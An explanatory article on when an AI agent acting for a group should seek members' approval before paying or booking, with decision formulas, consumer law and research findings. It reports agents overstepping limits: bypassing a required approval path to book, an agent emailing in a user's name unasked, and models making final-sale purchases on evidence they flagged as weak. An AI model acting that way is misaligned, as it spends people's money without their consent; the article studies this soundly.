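# When an AI agent needs a group's approval to spend shared money or make a binding booking

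## Background: one agent, several people, one payment

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for someone. It can open websites, fill in forms, send messages, phone businesses and, in a growing number of consumer products, make payments. Permission is fairly simple when the agent acts for one person, because whoever gives the instruction also owns the money and lives with the result. It is harder when the agent acts for a group. When friends plan a trip, flatmates shop for the week or a club rents a hall, one payment by the agent can spend the money of people who never saw the request. When may the agent go ahead without asking, and whose approval does it need otherwise?

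People already buy a good deal of travel this way, and they often travel together. The start-up Instinct has a personal agent that takes requests by text message and phone call. Its founder, Noah Shinn, told a podcast that purchases through the agent were nearing an annual rate of $1 billion and that travel made up about half. The figures are his own, as reported by the Israeli business daily Globes in *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*.

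### How an assistant comes to act for several people

An assistant often ends up acting for a group because somebody adds it to a shared chat thread, where everyone can write to it. This can also happen when flatmates split the cost of a subscription and all use the same login, with one flatmate's card saved on the account. Or one member asks a personal assistant to book for everybody, and the others learn about the assistant from the confirmation email.

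Researchers have studied these situations mostly one at a time. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) brought the work together in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a scoping review, which maps existing research without pooling the results into one estimate. They searched five databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026, found 4,086 records, and included 58 studies. From these they drew 118 "risk instances", each a traceable case in which an assistant designed for one user involved someone else and a risk followed.

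They sorted the cases into five pathways. Several people may use the same assistant, one user's assistant may deal with other people and their agents, or separate users may rely on the same underlying system, such as a shared memory. Someone who never uses the assistant can also be involved, through another person's mailbox and files or through a microphone that picks up bystanders.

The findings on authority are most relevant to purchases. Some assistants followed the instruction of a person with less authority over that of a person with more. In one reviewed study, agents could bypass a required approval path, so an invalid approval led to a booking. The task then looked complete, and the people affected could not easily find out whose contribution had produced the outcome. Only 32 of the 118 instances came with a response that someone had implemented or tested, and Chen and colleagues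 found no demonstrated safeguard that reliably prevents an invalid authorisation from leading to a real transaction. They suggest that an assistant should keep each approval attached to the action and check that it is still valid just before committing. They acknowledge that this would mean more interruptions and more work for the participants.

The review is good evidence that such failures can happen, but it is no evidence of how often they happen to four friends with a holiday fund. Its counts reflect what researchers chose to study, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and only five of the 118 instances concerned travel planning or booking. Thirty of the 58 studies were preprints, and 24 of the instances rested on argument without data.

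### Why most assistants obey one user

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, and a template gives each one a role: system (the operator's standing instructions), user or assistant. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces models' habit of assuming a single user to this format and to how they are trained. The usual template has only one role for humans, so in the interfaces tested, several people's messages had to share it, with each sender's name in front as ordinary text. Instruction tuning teaches a model to give one good response to one conversation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, typically reduces those judgements to a single score. Neither stage gives the model a separate record of who each person is, what they want and what they may authorise.

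Yang and colleagues write the many-user case as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{a} \sum_{i} w_i\, U_i(a; C_i, p_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in F(C^{\text{share}}, \Pi)$$

Here *a* is an action, such as paying for a house. *U*ᵢ measures how well the action serves person *i*, given that person's private circumstances *C*ᵢ and level of authority *p*ᵢ. The weight *w*ᵢ sets how much person *i* counts. *F* is the set of actions that a policy Π permits, given the information the group shares (*C* with the label "share"). The weights and the policy come from outside the model.

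The formula's sum and its constraint can lead to different decisions. Suppose a booking is worth €100 to each of three friends and costs the fourth €250. With equal weights the sum is +€50, so an agent that only maximises the sum will book. If the policy requires everyone's yes and the fourth friend has said no, the booking lies outside *F* and the agent may not make it, whatever the sum. A requirement for approval is naturally a constraint of this kind. It limits what the agent may do even when the agent estimates that the total benefit is positive. That estimate may be wrong, since only the fourth friend knows the booking would cost her €250.

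The benchmark that accompanies the formula covers cases where the rule is already settled, such as when a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's. Yang and colleagues leave groups without settled weights to future work, and groups of friends usually have none. They warn that a model without a rule for conflicts may favor whoever words a request most assertively or a role that appears often. They tested 26 models and found frequent failures when users' wishes conflicted.

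### What assistants in group chats can buy

Agents that make payments also mostly follow the one-person pattern. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can check out through ChatGPT Wallet, which holds the user's payment cards. OpenAI tells users in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they "review and approve every purchase". The approval is a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan, and it leaves a record of the purchase, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Meta's agent Muse books and pays for travel, and Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel* reports that it seeks its user's approval before confirming a purchase. Each person's Muse runs on its own dedicated machine, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

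In group chats, some of the best-known assistants have only helped people talk and plan. The tools OpenAI enabled in ChatGPT's group chats were search, image and file upload, image generation and dictation. Each answer counted against the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was answering. OpenAI is now retiring these chats, and nobody has been able to start or join one since July 9, 2026 (*Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*). WhatsApp advertises its built-in Meta AI for coordinating a meet-up or making images for the group, and Microsoft (2025) offered Copilot in messaging apps to turn group plans into a to-do list.

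Smaller companies have gone further. Zest, a restaurant app, launched a concierge in November 2026 that people can add to a group chat. It weighs the participants' tastes against each other, suggests places, and books tables through the reservation services OpenTable and Resy, according to Laguilles (2026) in *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats*. For several other services it only supplies a link, so a person has to make the booking. Laguilles doesn't mention a step where each diner confirms. According to a promotional post on Product Hunt, a site for new software, the assistant Tidy can also find a place that suits everyone in the chat and then make a booking for the group. Wabi, which opened to the public on October 19, 2026, has a shared chat where the assistant can help a group plan a trip, and users can connect financial accounts for certain tasks, according to EconoTimes'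 *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026).

Instinct is a more awkward case because it starts as one person's agent. A single user can add it to a group chat, where the other participants can try it out, according to *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*, an article in the Emirati daily Al Bayan. The article also reports that the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton's Instinct sent an email in her name before showing it to her, although she was the only person it had to ask. The message was harmless, but she had expected the agent to check with her first, and she disconnected her mail.

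Some help pages do specify who in a group may do what. Aubrey is an assistant that its owner can open to a group. *Group Access to Integrations*, one of its help pages, says that the owner first approves an action for the agent itself, then ticks a box that lets the group's participants trigger it. For example, any parent in a carpool can tell Aubrey who is driving, and Aubrey updates the sheet. Pally, another group-chat assistant, requires the person who adds it to an iMessage or Telegram group to confirm this in a private chat, but anyone in the group can pause or stop its scheduled posts. These rules concern spreadsheets and reminders, though a group could sensibly want the same difference between starting and stopping when its money is involved.

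### Four questions in one payment

A fingerprint scan at checkout shows that the cardholder agreed, but this leaves much unsettled when the purchase is for a group. Any payment raises four questions: who asked for the purchase, whose money pays for it, who is bound by the contract with the seller, and who uses what is bought. When someone buys a phone charger for herself, she is the answer to all four, so a system designed for one user can safely treat them as a single question. In each of the invented cases below, the four answers are different sets of people.

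| | Household grocery order | Club's deposit on a hall | Group flight to a wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | One flatmate, who typed "the usual, please" | The events secretary | One cousin |
| Whose money pays | The kitty of all three flatmates | The subscriptions of all forty members | The grandmother, by card |
| Whom the contract binds | The flatmate with the supermarket account | The treasurer, who signed the hire form in her own name | The six cousins named on the tickets |
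| Who uses it | The three flatmates and a weekend guest | Twelve players and a visiting team | Five cousins, because one falls ill |

An agent that consults the wrong people makes a different mistake in each case. If it asks only the travellers about the flight, it misses the grandmother, who is paying. If it asks only the tournament players, it misses 28 club members whose subscriptions are part of the deposit, and perhaps the treasurer, whom the hall's owner will turn to if the club changes its mind. The weekend guest has put nothing into the kitty and doesn't owe the supermarket anything, so the agent doesn't need her approval for the groceries, though her nut allergy still affects what it should buy.

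Asking an agent to buy or book something doesn't give a person authority over anyone else's money. The approval that matters is from the people who pay or are party to the contract, because they are the ones who can lose. The agent can collect the users' wishes along the way. Banks have long dealt with the difference between owning money and being able to spend it in joint accounts, where two people own the money and one of them may be able to spend it alone. Chen and colleagues ask policymakers to separate roles in a similar way for AI assistants, with guidance that spells out "whose information, preference, instruction, resource, or action is involved" at each point.

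### Terms

A *member* is a person the agent acts for whose money or obligations a purchase affects. The grandmother is a member for the flight, but the weekend guest is not a member for the groceries.

A *commitment* is an action by the agent that takes money or effort to undo, such as a payment or a confirmed booking. Comparing prices and drafting a message to a landlord are not commitments.

*Exposure* is what a member stands to lose, at a given date, if a commitment turns out to be unwanted. The date matters because the same booking can be harmless in March and expensive in June, after the cancellation period ends. Exposure can also differ between members of one group, such as the club's treasurer and an ordinary subscriber.

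An *approval rule* determines whether a commitment needs approval from one member, a delegate, a majority or everyone. A *delegate* is a member whom the others have explicitly named to approve certain commitments for them. Someone who always does the group's organising is not a delegate unless the others have named them as one.

A *standing limit* lets an agent spend or book without asking, within bounds that people set in advance on the amount, kind of purchase, merchant or period. Google's Gemini assistant has a simple one, a hard spending cap that the user sets before the agent starts (Newsroom America, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*, 2026). OpenAI plans more detailed controls for its wallet, with spending limits and pre-approved categories or time periods (Perez, *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*). In both cases,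 one user sets limits on their own money. A group has to agree on the limit before the agent can rely on it, so it needs an approval rule for setting the limit too.

### Four friends and a holiday house

Ines, Jonas, Petra and Tom have each paid the same amount into a travel fund, and the agent in their group chat can pay from it. They have found a house offered at two rates. The first is €1,200, or €300 each, and is non-refundable. The second is €1,240, or €310 each, with free cancellation until 14 days before arrival. The agent posts both rates in the chat, and Ines writes "book it".

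Ines made the request, but the money belongs to all four of them, and all four plan to stay in the house. The contract will bind the person whose name the agent enters on the booking form, and nobody has said who that should be. Ines also hasn't said which rate she means. If the software puts the whole chat into a single user role, the model receives her two-word message in the same form as an instruction from someone who owns the entire fund.

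The two rates differ much more in risk than in price. At the non-refundable rate of €1,200, each friend could lose €300 from the moment the agent pays. The flexible rate of €1,240 costs each of them €10 more, but they can cancel without losing money until the fourteenth day before arrival. After that, each could lose €310. This assumes that the four would split a loss equally. If three of them let the fourth drop out and repaid her share, a wasted non-refundable booking would cost the three €400 each.

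Jonas, Petra and Tom have not yet replied.

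## Weighing the cost of asking against the cost of a wrong booking

Ines has written "book it" about a house, and her three friends have not answered. The agent can pay now, ask everyone, or wait for more messages. If it pays, a friend may turn out not to want the house. If it asks, all four people have to stop and read a message, and someone else may take the house before they reply. Which mistake is worse depends on how much each friend could lose, and that changes with the date.

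### How exposure changes over time

A member's exposure to a booking depends on their share of the price, on how much the seller would refund at a given date, and on what it costs to cancel. For member *i* on date *t*:

$$E_i(t) = s_i\,P\,\bigl(1 - r(t)\bigr) + k_i$$

Here *P* is the price and *s*ᵢ is the member's share of it. The seller would refund a fraction *r*(*t*) on date *t*, and *k*ᵢ is any further loss from cancelling, such as a fee or the time it takes.

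Suppose the four friends arrive on July 10. Free cancellation at the €1,240 rate then ends on June 26. Suppose also that the owner would accept the €1,200 in two parts: a 30% deposit that she keeps whatever happens, and a balance that falls due on May 15 and that she doesn't refund afterwards. Leaving out the effort of cancelling, each friend's exposure would be:

| Arrangement | Until May 15 | May 16 to June 26 | After June 26 |
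|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable, €1,200 | €300 | €300 | €300 |
| Deposit and balance, €1,200 | €90 | €300 | €300 |
| Free cancellation, €1,240 | €0 | €0 | €310 |

The amount the group could lose jumps on particular dates and stays level between them. If the June 26 cancellation deadline passes with no action, the four friends are as committed as if they had paid a non-refundable €1,240. An agent that books the flexible rate in March therefore has a second decision to make in June. It needs to store the deadline with its hour and time zone and raise the matter early enough for people to reply.

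Members of a group can stand to lose different amounts. If Petra pays €200 for the small room, she can lose €200. If a club hall costs €400, each of the forty subscribers stands to lose €10, but the treasurer who signed for it could owe the whole €400 if the club doesn't pay.

### When the law lets buyers change their minds

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the Consumer Rights Directive, gives consumers 14 days to withdraw without a reason from a contract made at a distance, such as an online order. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services. The seller must refund the price and standard delivery within 14 days of hearing about the withdrawal, normally to the same means of payment. A group's refund therefore normally goes to the card used for the booking, and someone then has to pass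 the money on.

If the four friends ordered a kayak for the holiday, they would therefore risk little more than the return postage until two weeks after it arrived. But Article 16(l) removes the right of withdrawal for accommodation that isn't a residence, car rental, catering and leisure services whenever the contract sets a date or period. That covers the house, a hire car, a boat trip and a caterer for Saturday night. Unlike a returned kayak, these bookings can't be resold once their dates have passed.

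Article 3(3)(k) excludes passenger transport from most of the directive, so the 14-day right also doesn't apply to plane and train tickets. Package holidays have their own directive. According to Belgium's economics ministry, the FPS Economy, consumers who book a trip, a plane ticket, a hotel room or a rental car online have no reflection period, and the seller doesn't have to refund them if they cancel. Fresh food is another exception, which matters for a shared grocery order.

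Some of the directive's other rules help an agent even when there is no right of withdrawal. The seller must disclose this before the contract binds the consumer. An agent that sees the notice should assume the group could lose the whole price once it pays, unless the seller's own terms are more generous. The order button must say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, and otherwise the consumer isn't bound. An agent can therefore tell from the label which click commits the group's money. Online marketplaces must also state whether the person offering something is a trader. If a private owner lets the holiday house, EU consumer rights don't apply to the contract. These rules are from the directive's text as of May 2022.

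The United States has a narrower rule that does cover flights. The *Customer Service Plan* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations gives a buyer at least 24 hours after making a reservation to back out, if the flight leaves a week or more later. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement* (2013), an airline can comply either by holding the seat at the quoted fare without payment or by taking payment and allowing cancellation without a penalty.

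For the six cousins flying to a wedding, this means a booking mistake costs their grandmother nothing if she catches it within 24 hours. If the tickets cost $250 each and are otherwise non-refundable, a mistake caught later could cost her $1,500. The rule doesn't protect her if the flight is five days away.

### Holds and refundable rates

The first way of complying with the airline rule is a hold, which puts no money at risk while the members decide. The second is a real purchase, which somebody must remember to cancel if the group says no. If the agent crashes overnight, the cousins lose their seats under a hold, whereas with a purchase their grandmother is left with six tickets.

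Neither the EU directive nor the US rule obliges the owner of a holiday house to hold it, but the agent can write to her and ask whether she would keep it until tomorrow evening. As long as the message doesn't promise a booking in return, it commits nobody, so the agent can send it without asking the group.

If the owner won't hold the booking, a refundable rate lets the group decide as late as June 26 for an extra €40. Unlike a hold, it takes the money out of the travel fund now, so the friends can't spend it on flights, and they lose the whole price if they miss the cancellation date. The agent should also check what "free cancellation" means in the seller's terms. If the refund excludes a service fee or comes as a voucher, the group won't get all its money back even if it cancels on the first day.

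### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way for software to decide whether to act or ask first. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft research system that examined the email a user had just opened and could then bring up the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help from the words in the message, using a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 emails. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

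Horvitz starts with the choice between acting and not acting. The user either has the goal (*G*) or doesn't (¬*G*), and the system either acts (*A*) or doesn't (¬*A*), which gives four outcomes with a utility *u* for each. The expected utility of an option is the average over the two cases, weighted by their probability. Acting and not acting are equally good at one particular probability of *G*. Setting the two expected utilities equal and solving gives this threshold:

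$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{\bigl[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)\bigr] + \bigl[u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)\bigr]}$$

The numerator is the harm done by an unwanted action, and the denominator is that harm plus the benefit of a wanted one. Suppose the house is worth €200 to the group above its price, and an unwanted non-refundable booking costs one friend €300. The threshold is then 300 / (300 + 200), or 60%. If these were the only two options, the agent should book whenever it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that everyone wants the house.

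Besides acting or doing nothing, an agent can ask. Asking usually does less harm than acting if the user doesn't want the action, and is slightly worse than acting if they do. The single threshold therefore becomes two, and the agent does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

In the holiday example, if asking costs €2 of attention per person, or €8 for all four, and there is a 10% chance of losing the house while they reply, the lower threshold is about 4% and the upper one about 91%. If each friend is 95% likely to be happy with the booking, and their views are independent, the chance that all four are happy is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. This is between the two thresholds, so the agent should ask.

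With a 30% chance of losing the house, the upper threshold drops to 81%, and the decision is very close. Horvitz describes similar shifts in LookOut. The threshold for acting rises when users are concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption annoys them more. It falls when they are in a hurry, because doing nothing is worse for them.

An agent has more reason to ask a group than a single user, because it can be confident that each person would agree and still be wrong about the group as a whole. If each person independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six cousins agree is 74%, and the chance that all forty members of a club agree is 13%.

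*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026), a survey of systems that start tasks on their own initiative, uses a similar list of options: stay silent, ask, assist or act. It gives more weight to waiting, because a silent agent can keep observing. Jonas may write "can't do July" in the next hour without anyone asking him. The value of waiting shrinks as the chance of losing the house grows.

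### The calculation for a group

LookOut had one user, who gained from a good guess and put up with a bad one. With several members, the agent has to add up what each of them might lose and what it costs to ask each of them. It should ask before committing when

$$\sum_i p_i\,E_i(t) \;>\; \sum_i c_i + q\,V$$

On the left, *p*ᵢ is the chance that member *i* objects and *E*ᵢ(*t*) is that member's exposure. On the right, *c*ᵢ is the cost of asking that member, *q* is the chance of losing the item while waiting, and *V* is the group's loss if that happens. The left side is valid even if members' objections aren't independent, because expected losses add up either way.

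The friends' numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Each friend has a 5% chance of objecting, answering a question takes €2 worth of attention, and the group values the house at €200 more than its price. The sum includes Ines because it was unclear which rate she meant by "book it". The agent has three main options.

1. It can book the non-refundable rate without asking. The expected loss is 0.05 × €300 × 4 = €60.
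2. It can ask first and book afterwards. This costs €8 plus the chance of losing the house × €200. With a 10% chance the total is €28, and with a 30% chance it is €68.
3. It can book the flexible rate and ask afterwards. This costs €8 for the questions and €40 for the higher price. Cancelling takes €5 of effort per objector, which adds 0.05 × €5 × 4 = €1. The total is €49.

How long the replies take now decides the matter. Suppose that each day there is a 10% chance that another group books the house.

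| Time needed for replies | Chance of losing the house | Ask first | Book flexible, then ask | Book non-refundable, don't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | **€28** | €49 | €60 |
| 2 days | 19% | **€46** | €49 | €60 |
| 3 days | 27% | €62 | **€49** | €60 |
| 4 days | 34% | €77 | **€49** | €60 |

Asking first is cheapest as long as the chance of losing the house is below 20.5%, which here means waiting up to two days. Above that, the flexible rate is cheapest. If the trip is less than two weeks away, free cancellation is no longer available, so the choice is between asking first and booking without asking. Asking is then cheaper up to a 26% chance of losing the house.

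A free hold is cheaper than every option in the table, because it leaves only the €8 for the questions. Even if the owner charged €15 to hold the house for a few days, the total would be €23. Asking without a hold would be cheaper only if the chance of losing the house were below 7.5%.

The same formula can be used to decide when to ask about the flexible booking. Until June 26, an unwanted booking costs each objector €5 of effort, so the expected loss is €1, too little to justify €8 of questions before the agent books. After that date, the expected loss is 0.05 × €310 × 4 = €62. Once the house is booked, waiting for replies no longer risks losing it, so a question in the weeks before June 26 is clearly worth €8. Someone may not reply by then, and how to interpret their silence is a separate problem.

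### Small purchases and large groups

If everyone has the same exposure and there is no hurry, the number of members cancels out, and the agent should ask when each person's exposure is more than *c*/*p*, the cost of a question divided by the chance of an objection. If a question costs €2 and the chance of an objection is 5%, the threshold is €40 per person. Three flatmates sharing a €60 grocery order each have €20 at stake, so the agent can order without asking. For a €180 order, each has €60 at stake, so it should ask.

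Asking everybody quickly stops being worthwhile as a fixed price is spread over more people. Asking all forty club members about a €400 hall takes €80 worth of attention, at €2 each, while the expected loss from a wrong booking is 0.05 × €400 = €20. The treasurer might have to bear the full €400 herself, though. Her expected loss alone would then be €20, and asking her takes only €2 worth of attention, so the agent should ask her. This is one reason clubs let a few people approve spending for the rest.

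The chance of objecting also differs from person to person. Say Petra is waiting to hear whether she can take leave in July, so she has a 30% chance of objecting, while the others have a 2% chance each. For a non-refundable booking, the expected loss is €90 from Petra's possible objection and €18 from the other three combined. Asking Petra one €2 question addresses most of that risk. If the agent must ask everyone, it should ask her first, since a no from her may save the others from having to think about it.

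### How far to trust the numbers

The 5% estimate matters most and is the hardest to know. At 4%, booking the non-refundable rate without asking costs €48, about the same as the flexible route. At 2% it costs €24, and asking first is cheaper only if the chance of losing the house is below 8%. Nobody can estimate a friend's mood to within two percentage points, so a gap of a few euros doesn't justify booking without asking.

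Two simplifications make the figures in the table's middle columns too high. Cancelling a flexible booking also refunds the €40, which lowers the €49 to about €42. Losing the house costs nothing if one of the friends would have refused it anyway, which lowers the cost of asking first. With both corrections, asking first still costs least at one and two days, and the flexible rate does at three and four.

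A third, more serious simplification is that the €60 includes objectors' losses but not everyone else's gains. If the house is worth €200 more than its price, each friend values the stay at €350 on average. With one objector, the other three still gain €50 each. An agent that subtracted this €150 from the objector's €300 loss would put the expected cost of booking blind at about €33. On the corrected figures, booking blind would be the cheapest option from the second day onwards.

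If the agent made that trade, it would be spending €300 of Petra's money, based on its own guess about what she wants, so that three friends could each gain €50. Arithmetic can't determine whether the agent may do that, so the sum above leaves out the others' gains. A group that was happy to share such losses could reasonably include them.

The calculation also can't give an agent permission. Tang and colleagues' model separates the agent's estimate of what the user wants, including whether the user would be willing to give permission, from a ledger of permissions the user has actually given. The ledger records each permission's purpose, the actions it covers and its expiry date. Evidence from behavior changes the estimate, but only a verified act of consent changes the ledger.

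This applies to the flexible booking too. Paying €1,240 from the fund is a commitment even if the friends can reverse it, so the agent needs their prior agreement to make refundable bookings. Without that agreement, the agent can only place a hold or ask first, however cheap the flexible rate looks in the table. Where the friends' approval rule leaves some discretion, the agent can use the formula to decide what to do.

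### Checking before the checkout

A booking is a series of steps in which the agent reads the dates from the chat, searches, filters, picks a rate, fills in a form and pays. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) asked at which steps an agent should stop and let its user check the work. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip, and seven disliked being able to check only at the end. One common kind of error was a mismatch between an agent's log and its screenshot. In one case, the log listed July 4 as the chosen start date, but the screenshot showed July 9.

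The participants usually confirmed the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything after that point. Zhou and colleagues modeled this process by giving each step a probability of success and counting every state after the first mistake as wrong. The model gives the expected time to get from any point in the task to a later one if the user checks only at the later point. An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest total time.

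In one five-step illustration, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the last three 85% to 90%. The best schedule has frequent checks while errors are likely, then a single check for steps four and five. Frequent checks waste time when the agent is reliable, but with too few, finding a mistake takes a long search and there is a lot of work to redo.

They then tested such schedules against a single check at the end, with 48 participants from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Of the participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. With intermediate checks, participants spent more time confirming but less time searching and waiting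 for the agent to redo its work.

Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong near the start and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a planted error, so the time saved would be smaller with an agent that rarely fails. The preference for intermediate checks is a strong result, but participants compared them only with checking at the end.

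For purchases, the bigger limitation is that the model counts only time. If the agent enters the wrong week at the start of a search, the mistake takes minutes to fix because every later step has to be redone. If it selects a non-refundable rate on the last page, the mistake takes seconds to fix before payment but costs €1,200 afterwards. A model that minimises time gives the second mistake very little weight. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the fee for changing a wrong flight as an example. They suggest counting money and risk as well as time when a step has to be redone, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is thought to be.

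The model also has only one user. If all four friends had to confirm every checkpoint, three checks would cost €24 of attention at €2 a question, while redoing the search would take the agent as long as before, so fewer checks would be worth making. As a compromise, Ines, who started the request, could confirm the dates and number of beds early on, and everyone who must approve the purchase could review the final offer before payment. The study didn't test this, but it addresses both the time wasted by early mistakes and the money wasted by late ones.

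### Limiting the number of questions

The €2 per question is also too simple, because some questions are more of a nuisance than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a "user-attention cost". Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A question is worth asking if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up.

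Two people compared conversations that had the same number of questions. In 75% of the cases where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring. The value of the questions explained this far better than their length did. On this scale, if a clear and necessary question costs €2, a muddled and pointless one costs up to €6, or up to €24 when four people have to read it. "Which rate should I book?" passes all four tests, but "Are you still thinking of July?" fails if the friends settled that in the chat last week.

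Zhang and colleagues then gave agents an interruption budget, a hard cap on the number of optional questions per task. They ran eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users, who revealed some of their preferences only when asked. A budget of one question cut the attention cost by 73%, two by 52%, and three by 36%. The agents scored 86% to 94% as high on the tasks as they did with unlimited questions.

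That last figure overstates how well budgets work, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the score. Of the extra score that came from asking, a budget of one question kept 49%, and a budget of three kept 80%. Questions beyond the third were worth about half as much as the average question. Telling the models to ask sparingly saved only 16% of the cost.

A cap doesn't determine which questions the agent asks. When Zhang and colleagues had agents review each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the cost fell by a further 13% with little loss in the score. Without that record, the review made things worse. The record keeps the user's own words separate from what the agent finds out with its tools. This helps keep the agent from treating a fact as a preference, such as assuming that a customer wants a larger size because it is in stock. Similarly, a house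 with four beds and a free week in July is no evidence that Tom wants to go.

The effect of reviewing an agent's questions can depend on how much people say without being asked. With a budget of one question, reviewing raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for. It lowered the score by 2.5 points when the users followed the benchmarks' original instructions, and Zhang and colleagues don't know which kind of user is more realistic. Friends planning a trip usually talk a lot among themselves, though rarely about how much they could afford to lose, so an agent in their chat may need to ask about preferences less often than one that deals with a single customer.

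The budget does not count exchanges that the rules of a task require, such as proving one's identity or a mandatory confirmation. A group should make the same exception. It could limit the agent to one or two questions per trip about details like sea views and parking, but not limit the approval requests that the group's own rule requires. Otherwise the agent could use up its questions on the sea view and be unable to ask for approval of the €1,200 payment.

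## Where people draw the line on automatic purchases, and where models do

A group may well want a say in a €1,200 house, but hardly any group wants one in a carton of milk. People differ about where between the two an agent should stop and ask, though most seem to put that point early. In a survey of 25,590 people by the consultancy Accenture, 74% would hand routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase by itself. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites those figures and then examines particular purchases, which a general survey question can't cover.

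### Changing one factor at a time

How well a product suits someone and how far an agent may go towards buying it are separate questions. Shimizu and colleagues give the example of a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and whose agent finds a discounted sneaker with a wide toe. She would probably like it, but she may still want the agent to ask her before buying if the shop refuses returns or if nothing on the page shows that the shoe is soft.

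The test cases start from real reviews. For clothes and shoes, the researchers chose Amazon shoppers who had raised the same concern, such as fit, about at least two purchases. For hotels, they took concerns such as noise from Booking.com reviews. Around each concern they wrote a favourable case, in which the item suits the user's taste, the product information settles the concern, the price is well below the user's limit, the seller accepts returns and there is plenty of stock. They then changed one factor at a time:

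- the evidence, by removing the relevant information or making reviews disagree
- reversibility, by making the sale final
- the price, including a suspicious bargain from a seller with no ratings
- urgency, by saying that stock was low

Another version made the item a poor match for the user's taste, and a few combined several changes. There were 15 starting cases with 18 versions of each, 270 in total.

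Fifteen people read the cases as if the profile were their own. For each case, they chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. One person judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each, so every case has four or five answers.

Sixteen models from four vendors received the same kinds of cases. The user's instruction had five versions, ranging from one that told the agent to ask if it had any doubt to one that ended "don't bother checking with me".

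### What people allowed

Even in the most favourable case, 37 of the 63 answers rejected automatic purchase (33 were "confirm first" and four were "don't buy"). When a buyer can return an item for about $8, the expected loss would rarely justify interrupting her to confirm. Perhaps people want to make the decision themselves even when a mistake costs little, though the study didn't collect their reasons.

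Across all the versions, people allowed automatic purchase in 50% of their answers about hotels and 25% of those about fashion.

They also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was about 0.25. The disagreement depended on what was wrong with the purchase:

| What the case changed | Two people gave the same answer | All four or five people gave the same answer |
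|---|---|---|
| Final sale | 71% | 53% |
| Weak evidence | 56% | 27% |
| Nothing (most favourable case) | 55% | 27% |
| Low stock | 55% | 27% |
| Price | 39% | 7% |
| Suspicious bargain | 35% | 0% |
| Poor match to taste | 34% | 0% |
| All 270 cases | 51% | 20% |

Several rows are based on only 15 cases, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between final sales and prices is large, however. Nearly everyone wanted to confirm a final sale, but people disagreed about when something was too expensive to buy without asking.

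### What models did with the same purchases

With the most cautious instruction, the models almost never bought automatically when the evidence was weak. With the most permissive one, they still held back in an average of 60% of such cases for clothes and 59% for hotels, but the models differed widely. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 held back nearly every time, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini almost never did.

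The models did worse on final sales. They held back from 81% of non-refundable hotel bookings under the most cautious instruction and 10% under the most permissive. For clothes on final sale, the share fell from 92% to 17%. The wording of one sentence largely determined whether a model would make the kind of purchase that people most agreed they wanted to confirm.

Price hardly affected whether the models bought an item until it exceeded the user's stated limit. Under the three more permissive instructions, they bought the favourable item 91% to 99% of the time, whether it cost 12% or 90% of the limit. When it cost 20% more than the limit, they bought it 0.4% of the time. A stated limit therefore restrains models far better than their own judgment of what is expensive.

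In 60% of the purchases they made on weak evidence, the models had labelled that evidence missing or conflicting in their own output. They also bought 89% of the items described as a poor match for the user's taste. Under the standard prompt, the models asked for confirmation in 4% of cases, while people chose that option in 50%.

Some of this overreach is debatable. A user who writes "don't bother checking with me" has arguably given the model permission, and Shimizu and colleagues compared every instruction with the same set of human answers. The argument is weaker in a group. If Ines types that sentence into the chat, she gives up only her own chance to be asked, not Jonas's, Petra's or Tom's.

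### Fitting an agent to one person

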